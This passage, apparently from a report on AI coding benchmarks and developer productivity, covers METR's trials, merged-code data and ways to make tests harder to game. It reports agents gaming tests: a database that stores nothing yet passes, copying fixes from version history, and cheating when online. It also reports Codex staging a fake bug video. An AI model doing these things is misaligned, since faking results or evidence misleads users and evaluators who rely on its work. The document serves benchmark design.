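That result is now history, since the models are nearly two years old. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

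| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means AI saved time. Both later intervals include zero, so these results alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR nevertheless thinks AI probably sped developers up, and by more than the table shows, because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that benefited most.

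Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

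For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. If AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 50% on the other five, it cuts the total from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. But if the developer keeps four of the tasks that benefit most out of the experiment, the remaining six would take 60 hours by hand and 50 with AI, so the experiment would find a saving of only about 17%.

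Agents also made it harder to measure time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. A developer who worked on two tasks during the same three hours might record three hours for each. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they used AI, so a time saving could come with better or worse code.

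*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected to finish much faster with AI. This suggests that developers could partly predict where AI would help, but that the gains were modest even on promising tasks. The reanalysis can't show how AI would have affected the tasks they never submitted.

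In a later summary, METR described newer models as causing "material acceleration". A speedup seems plausible, but part of the evidence is developers' own reports, and in the first trial developers were wrong about whether AI helped them at all. It is more persuasive that some refused to work without AI, since they gave up paid work on tasks they had chosen themselves. Even so, people may avoid a task because doing it by hand has become unpleasant, not just because it is slower. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

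### Has output risen along with scores?

Scores rose in this period. Dubach, a blogger, cites METR time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a twelvefold increase in about a year. No experiment has found a comparable increase in how much programmers get done, though METR's second experiment began too early to test Opus 4.6 properly.

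Records of merged code offer another way to look for an effect. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each day on which a contributor worked:

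| Quarter | Days studied | Days with at least 24 hours' worth of work |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unassisted work in a day and still sleep, so if the estimates are right, those days strongly suggest help from AI. For the typical pull request, however, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so the upward trend is more believable than the exact percentages. Epoch AI treats the estimated hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or chosen a simpler design rather than write all the same code by hand.

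Anthropic reported an even larger increase, with its staff merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The conclusion assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because agents in SlopCodeBench wrote far more redundant code than people did. If half of the new code were padding, the real increase would be fourfold, and the estimated gain in researchers' output would be smaller.

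Counting finished jobs avoids the problem of judging output by the amount of code. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, uses real freelance projects, including web apps, data analysis, architecture and animation. Human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months.

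This is strong evidence that models have become more useful, since the standard is whether a paying client would accept the work. But some of the increase may come from better harnesses rather than better models. The harness let the agents operate more than 30 professional programs, gave them up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and included a second agent that criticised their work so they could revise it. Most projects still fell short of professional quality.

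### Why might a better model change so little?

Scores can rise much faster than productivity even if nobody games the benchmark. Much of a programmer's work isn't writing code. If coding takes up a share c of someone's time and AI makes it k times as fast, the overall speedup is

speedup = 1 / (1 − c + c/k)

If a programmer spends 30% of the week coding, making coding ten times faster speeds up their work overall by a factor of 1.37. Infinitely fast coding would raise that only to 1.43, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before. To gain much more, the programmer would have to use AI for meetings, design or testing as well, or spend more of the week coding.

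Reiter's *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, from early 2025, compared SWE-bench with a 2024 study by Pandey and colleagues, in which 26 engineers used GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, on real projects and kept detailed logs. Copilot saved them about a third of their time on the tasks where they used it. The savings were largest for documentation, smallest for debugging and refactoring, and much larger for repetitive work than for complex work. The study left out requirements, design and coordination, so the saving across the engineers' whole jobs must have been smaller. Reiter also suspected that the engineers worked faster because they knew researchers were studying them.

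Reviewing takes time too. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand. A programmer first spends r minutes checking an agent's patch, and starts again by hand if it is wrong. If the patch is right with probability p, the expected time is

T = r + (1 − p)h

and the agent saves time only if p is greater than r/h. This table gives the expected time for a task that takes 60 minutes by hand:

| Chance that the patch is right | 15-minute review | 40-minute review |
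|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 70% | 33 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 46 minutes |

With the longer review, a model that is right half the time makes the programmer slower, and one that is right 70% of the time saves only two minutes. Something like this may have happened in METR's first trial, where the developers knew their projects well and could work quickly without help. A better model saves time in either column, but how much a team benefits depends on how quickly it can check the work.

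The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because a wrong answer can still be useful. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex gave several wrong answers, then supported one with a convincing video of the bug, which it had staged in an artificial browser environment. Luu discovered the fabrication when he tried to reproduce the bug by hand. The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu considered the exercise a huge time saver. It would have counted as a failure on a benchmark that allowed only one answer. But a less suspicious user might have accepted the fake video and lost time as a result.

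Benchmark tasks also come with clearer instructions than much ordinary work, where people often have to find out what a customer wants before they can start. People at work pick up unwritten knowledge too, such as why a company bills one group of customers differently. Specific Labs chose tasks that depend on each company's own rules and conventions, which may help explain the low scores on Real-SWE. A new employee can learn these from colleagues over several months, but a model in a one-attempt test has only the information it receives at the start. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 close to human experts on many intellectual tasks done on a computer, but points out that such tasks are only part of most jobs.

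Adoption takes time as well. In February 2026, METR put the share of GitHub commits written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 4%. That figure leaves out other agents and any AI-written code that people committed under their own names, but a lot of programming probably still happened without an agent. Distrust may be one obstacle. According to Dubach, 46% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey distrusted AI output, and 66% named answers that were "almost right but not quite" as their biggest frustration. Favourable views of AI tools had fallen from 70% to 60%, even though benchmark scores were rising.

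## Can coding tests be made harder to game?

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study that gave 56 models the same practice before testing them, has written a book about benchmarks. He considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Benchmark designers have tried many fixes, but most work against one kind of gaming and create a new problem.

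### New tasks and secret tasks

A model can't have memorised a solution that didn't exist when its training data ended. LiveCodeBench, which uses puzzles from programming contests, was an early benchmark to use this fact. It groups problems by date, as Ganhotra explains, so evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. If the model does much worse on those than on older problems of similar difficulty, memorisation probably inflated its score on the older ones. SWE-rebench applies the same idea to issues from GitHub.

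New tasks protect a benchmark only temporarily, because developers can train their next models on them. The benchmark therefore needs a steady supply, and scores are hard to compare over time because one month's tasks may be harder than another's. The newest models also have the fewest tasks published after their training data ended. If a benchmark adds 40 tasks a month and a model's training data ended two months ago, only 80 tasks are safe to use, and a score of 70% on them has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Contest puzzles are also limited because, as Epoch AI points out, engineers mostly work in large codebases, not on isolated problems.

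DeepSWE consists of 113 tasks written from scratch. The solutions were never submitted to the projects, according to Epoch AI, so an agent has no merged pull request to copy. But anyone can run the tasks through Harbor, a site that distributes the benchmark, and future models may train on them.

Keeping tasks secret protects them for longer, but it stops outsiders from checking them. Because OpenAI could read SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, it could estimate that about 30% of them were broken. If a company had kept the same tasks private, buyers would have seen only the scores. Private tasks also don't stay completely secret, since an evaluator testing a commercial model usually has to send them to the developer's servers.

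Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* is a compromise, with 50 public tasks and 50 private ones. Outsiders can examine the public tasks, and a model that does much better on them than on the private ones has probably seen or practised them. With so few tasks, though, a model that scores around 60% would need a gap of about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Closed environments and audited runs

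A closed environment stops agents from looking up fixes, a practice that added 14 points to Claude Opus 4.8's score in Cursor's test. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, depends on such an environment. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent receives a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The originals are public projects such as SQLite, a widely used database, so their source code is easy to find online. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes the intended setup as a sealed machine with no internet access, source code or version history. Even with this setup, some of the originals' source code may have been in a model's training data.

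In an interview with Snorkel AI, SWE-bench co-creator John Yang said that models with internet access cheated up to 36% of the time. Nine AI judges could not agree on what counted as cheating. Removing a known shortcut in advance is therefore safer than relying on an AI judge to detect its use in the logs afterwards.

Audits can still reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to block. Shi, who presented DeepSWE at a 2026 conference, had searched agents' runs, including some on SWE-Bench Pro, for attempts to recover the fix from the version history. AI Engineer (2026) gives the reported rates of such attempts as 25% for Claude Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. It adds that Shi gave no exact denominators and that the attempts didn't necessarily succeed. Version 1.1 of DeepSWE has safeguards against this shortcut.

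### Breaking programs on purpose

Test designers also need to check whether their tests accept wrong solutions. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells computer scientist Ion Stoica's story of a coding agent that made a simple database roughly six times faster. The database passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each expected value when the test requested it.

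Here is a small test with the same weakness. It saves 100 values and reads them back:

```python
for key in range(100):
    store.put(key, key * 2)
for key in range(100):
    assert store.get(key) == key * 2
```

And here is a deliberately broken program that passes it:

```python
class BrokenStore:
    def put(self, key, value):
        pass              # saves nothing
    def get(self, key):
        return key * 2    # calculates the expected answer
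```

The test's author can find the weakness before any AI system takes the test by writing `BrokenStore` and running the test on it. One more check is enough to reject `BrokenStore`. The test could save 7 under key 1 and check that it gets 7 back, which would fail because `BrokenStore` returns 2.

*GameLogicBench* has 72 tasks in which agents add rules to video games. It checks the tests for these tasks using deliberately broken programs, called mutants. Each mutant lacks exactly one required ability and must fail at least one test scenario. Two different correct programs must also pass, which guards against tests that accept only one way of solving the task.

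To see how much the mutants helped, the researchers went back to 36 tasks and graded the mutants with the tests they had before using any mutants. Those tests accepted 127 of 666 mutants, which revealed 24 missing checks. The researchers then added the checks and regraded the work of nine models in two harnesses, but only three results changed from pass to fail. The agents' programs had rarely benefited from the gaps, though the gaps would probably matter more if a developer used the tests as a training reward.

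Varying the test scenarios made a far bigger difference. In one task, a character must climb low steps from any direction without treating taller obstacles as steps. The agent can run a public example in which the character approaches a step from one side, but a hidden scenario has it approach from the other side, with a wall further along. If the researchers had graded only on the public examples, 418 of 488 failed submissions would have passed, and the average score would have been 58 points higher. SpecBench's held-out tests exposed the same kind of weakness in larger programs.

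This method takes a lot of work. The researchers started with about 200 ideas and ended up with 72 tasks. They also rejected any game rule whose correctness depends on how it looks or feels, so the stricter tests cover a narrower range of work. A mutant also can't reveal a requirement nobody thought of, since someone has to name an ability before removing it.

ProgramBench uses a check that takes less work, requiring every test to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. This removes tests that any program would pass, but a dummy is much easier to reject than a program that lacks only one ability.

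### Judging what tests can't measure

Human reviewers can notice that a patch duplicates existing code or will be hard to change. A member of OpenAI's evaluation team told the AI engineering podcast Latent Space that the team wanted new tests to cover maintainability and open-ended design decisions, with review by experts in the field.

However, human review is slow. If each patch takes 30 minutes, reviewing ten models' work on 500 tasks takes 2,500 hours, and every new model adds another 250. Reviewers also disagree, and those in METR's blind review rejected many human-written patches that their projects had merged.

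An AI judge is faster. It usually scores code against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Faros AI, a company that evaluates coding tools for businesses, tested such a judge on patches that had passed no tests and reported the results in *The effort halo*. The judge gave one model's failed patches an average of 0.86 out of 1, although that model had solved only 16% of the tasks overall. It gave lower scores to the failed patches of another model, which had solved 33%, even though human reviewers thought those patches looked closer to valid solutions. Faros AI concludes that the judge gave extra credit to failed code that looked well made.

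Tests can be wrong too, so some of the highly rated patches that failed may have been nearly right. Faros AI found that about 1% of the high-scoring failures on SWE-bench Verified failed only because of a mechanical problem such as a broken import. Using this kind of judge as a training reward could produce a model that writes tidy code whether or not it works.

Senior SWE-Bench reduces this risk by combining the judge with tests. To count as "tasteful", a patch must pass two sets of tests and meet four quality thresholds, so a patch that fails the tests doesn't count, however good its style. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 57.9% of the tasks by the basic standard and 34.7% by the tasteful one.

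Senior SWE-Bench also avoids tests that demand a function name the task description never mentions. An AI agent follows an expert's instructions to write tests that fit each submitted program, so the descriptions can be much shorter and more natural. Snorkel AI gives the example of a request to add Google Books as a data source. SWE-Bench Pro describes it in about 6,000 characters and mentions 39 names from the code, while Senior SWE-Bench uses 639 characters and mentions none. The disadvantage is that two models may face different tests on the same task, and a mistake by the testing agent could affect only one of them.

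### Objections to the newer benchmarks

Luu's *Bad benchmarks and evals* includes DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench among its examples of flawed benchmarks. Luu keeps seeing people cite these two to "prove" that their favourite model is better than everyone else's.

*Auditing DeepSWE* reports that four of the 113 reference solutions fail their own tests. The audit could not determine whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or the software around them was out of date. If those four tasks are impossible, they lower every model's score equally, by 3.5 points.

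The audit's objection to the harness is more serious for rankings. DeepSWE's makers say its shared harness matches or beats each company's own. According to the audit, they tested this on ten tasks, with three families of models and one run per combination. With ten tasks, a score of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 28 points, so the makers could easily have missed a large disadvantage for one company's models.

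In the launch discussion of *DeepSWE*, a commenter who runs a rival benchmark argued that any test with a single correct answer has a ceiling. The commenter's benchmark has agents compete in simulations that change regularly. Memorised answers would be of little use there, but winning may not show much about how well an agent fixes bugs.

Senior SWE-Bench drew criticism in a forum thread started by matt_d. One reader thought that having a language model make subjective judgments was fundamentally flawed. Another called the idea of tasteful code a product of programmers' egos and said that customers pay for software that works. That goes too far, because maintainers have practical reasons to reject code they can't easily change. A third reader asked what a competent human would score, which is harder to dismiss. METR had included human patches, so it could correct its results for strict reviewers.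 Without a similar human baseline for Senior SWE-Bench, nobody can say how far 34.7% is from a good engineer's score.

### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also report how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, they would also report a separate score for those. Ganhotra wants companies to follow the same rule for their internal benchmarks.

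The second score would be especially useful. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each SWE-Bench Pro task. If it had, anyone could have recalculated old scores using only the tasks OpenAI judged sound.

An audit trail also makes secrecy less of a problem, since a company can describe how it checked private tasks without revealing them. Outsiders would still have to trust that description unless the company let an independent auditor see the tasks or published the old tasks after replacing them. For public tasks, publishing a list of the unstated details that tests require would help future models pass them, so it would be better to add those details to the task descriptions.

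Papers on agent benchmarks often leave out important details about how the tests were run. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the failures. Four papers on older kinds of benchmarks averaged 0.66, while eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none described the test environment in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone in a single pass, so the exact averages are uncertain. Ghaderi also warns that a well-described result can still be wrong.

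Bean and colleagues ended their review of 445 benchmarks with eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with statistical methods, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. Only one of these is about leaked answers. A secret benchmark with perfect tests could still violate most of the other recommendations, for example if its designers called it a test of "senior" engineering without defining that.

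### Do the tasks still match how people use agents?

In a June 2026 position paper, Gorinova and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in the subject, argued that coding benchmarks no longer fit the way people use agents. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, provides data on this from 4,782 agent sessions of software engineers who use JetBrains' programming tools. In a third of the sessions, the engineer sent at least three messages. In these longer sessions, engineers switched between tasks such as planning, review, refactoring and asking questions about the code, whereas a typical benchmark task is to resolve one issue with one patch.

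Titov also compared long sessions from three public collections and found that they differed markedly. No benchmark can match all of them, so Titov recommends that designers name the kind of use they have in mind and imitate it.

A more realistic format doesn't necessarily change the score. When Titov had agents solve 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in several steps instead of one, the cost roughly doubled, but the agents didn't consistently solve more or fewer tasks. This is mildly reassuring about existing benchmarks, though splitting a bug fix into steps is still very different from planning a feature with a colleague.

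### Testing models on a team's own past work

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by running its own test, as many engineers apparently do. AI Engineer reports that Khial, another speaker at the conference, had not met anyone in six months who chose a model from leaderboards alone.

The team's finished work is a good source of tasks. For each task, someone restores the code to its state before the change, removes the later history, and describes the job as a colleague would have. Every model should get the same tools and instructions that the team uses. The team then runs its tests and reviews the patches without knowing which model wrote them. If old code no longer runs, a rubric can replace the tests, which is how Faros AI evaluates models on its customers' past work. Ganglani (2026), in *How to Benchmark AI Coding Tools on Your Own Repo*, also recommends human baselines, a count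 of defects and rules against gaming.

Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) suggests that a team start with five to ten common tasks and compare quality, cost, consistency and how well each model follows the team's instructions. It advises against tasks that every model passes or every model fails. Leaving those tasks out makes differences between models easier to see, but the score no longer estimates how much of the team's work a model can do.

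Five to ten tasks are enough to discover that a model ignores the team's conventions, but not to rank two good models. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 tasks and a pass rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

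| Tasks | Margin at a 70% pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±28 points |
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |

Comparing two models on the same tasks helps a little, because only the tasks where their results differ matter. Suppose that on 50 tasks, model A solves nine that B fails, and B solves three that A fails. A's score is 12 percentage points higher, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. A team with 50 tasks can therefore identify a much better model, but will often have to use price or speed to choose between models with similar scores.

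Running each task several times shows how reliable a model is, though it can't make up for having too few tasks. In *GameLogicBench*, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 27.8% in all three.

Microsoft recommends repeating the comparison whenever the model, harness or tools change. A team that keeps adjusting its prompts to do well on the same 50 tasks will eventually inflate its own scores, so it should reserve some tasks for the final choice.
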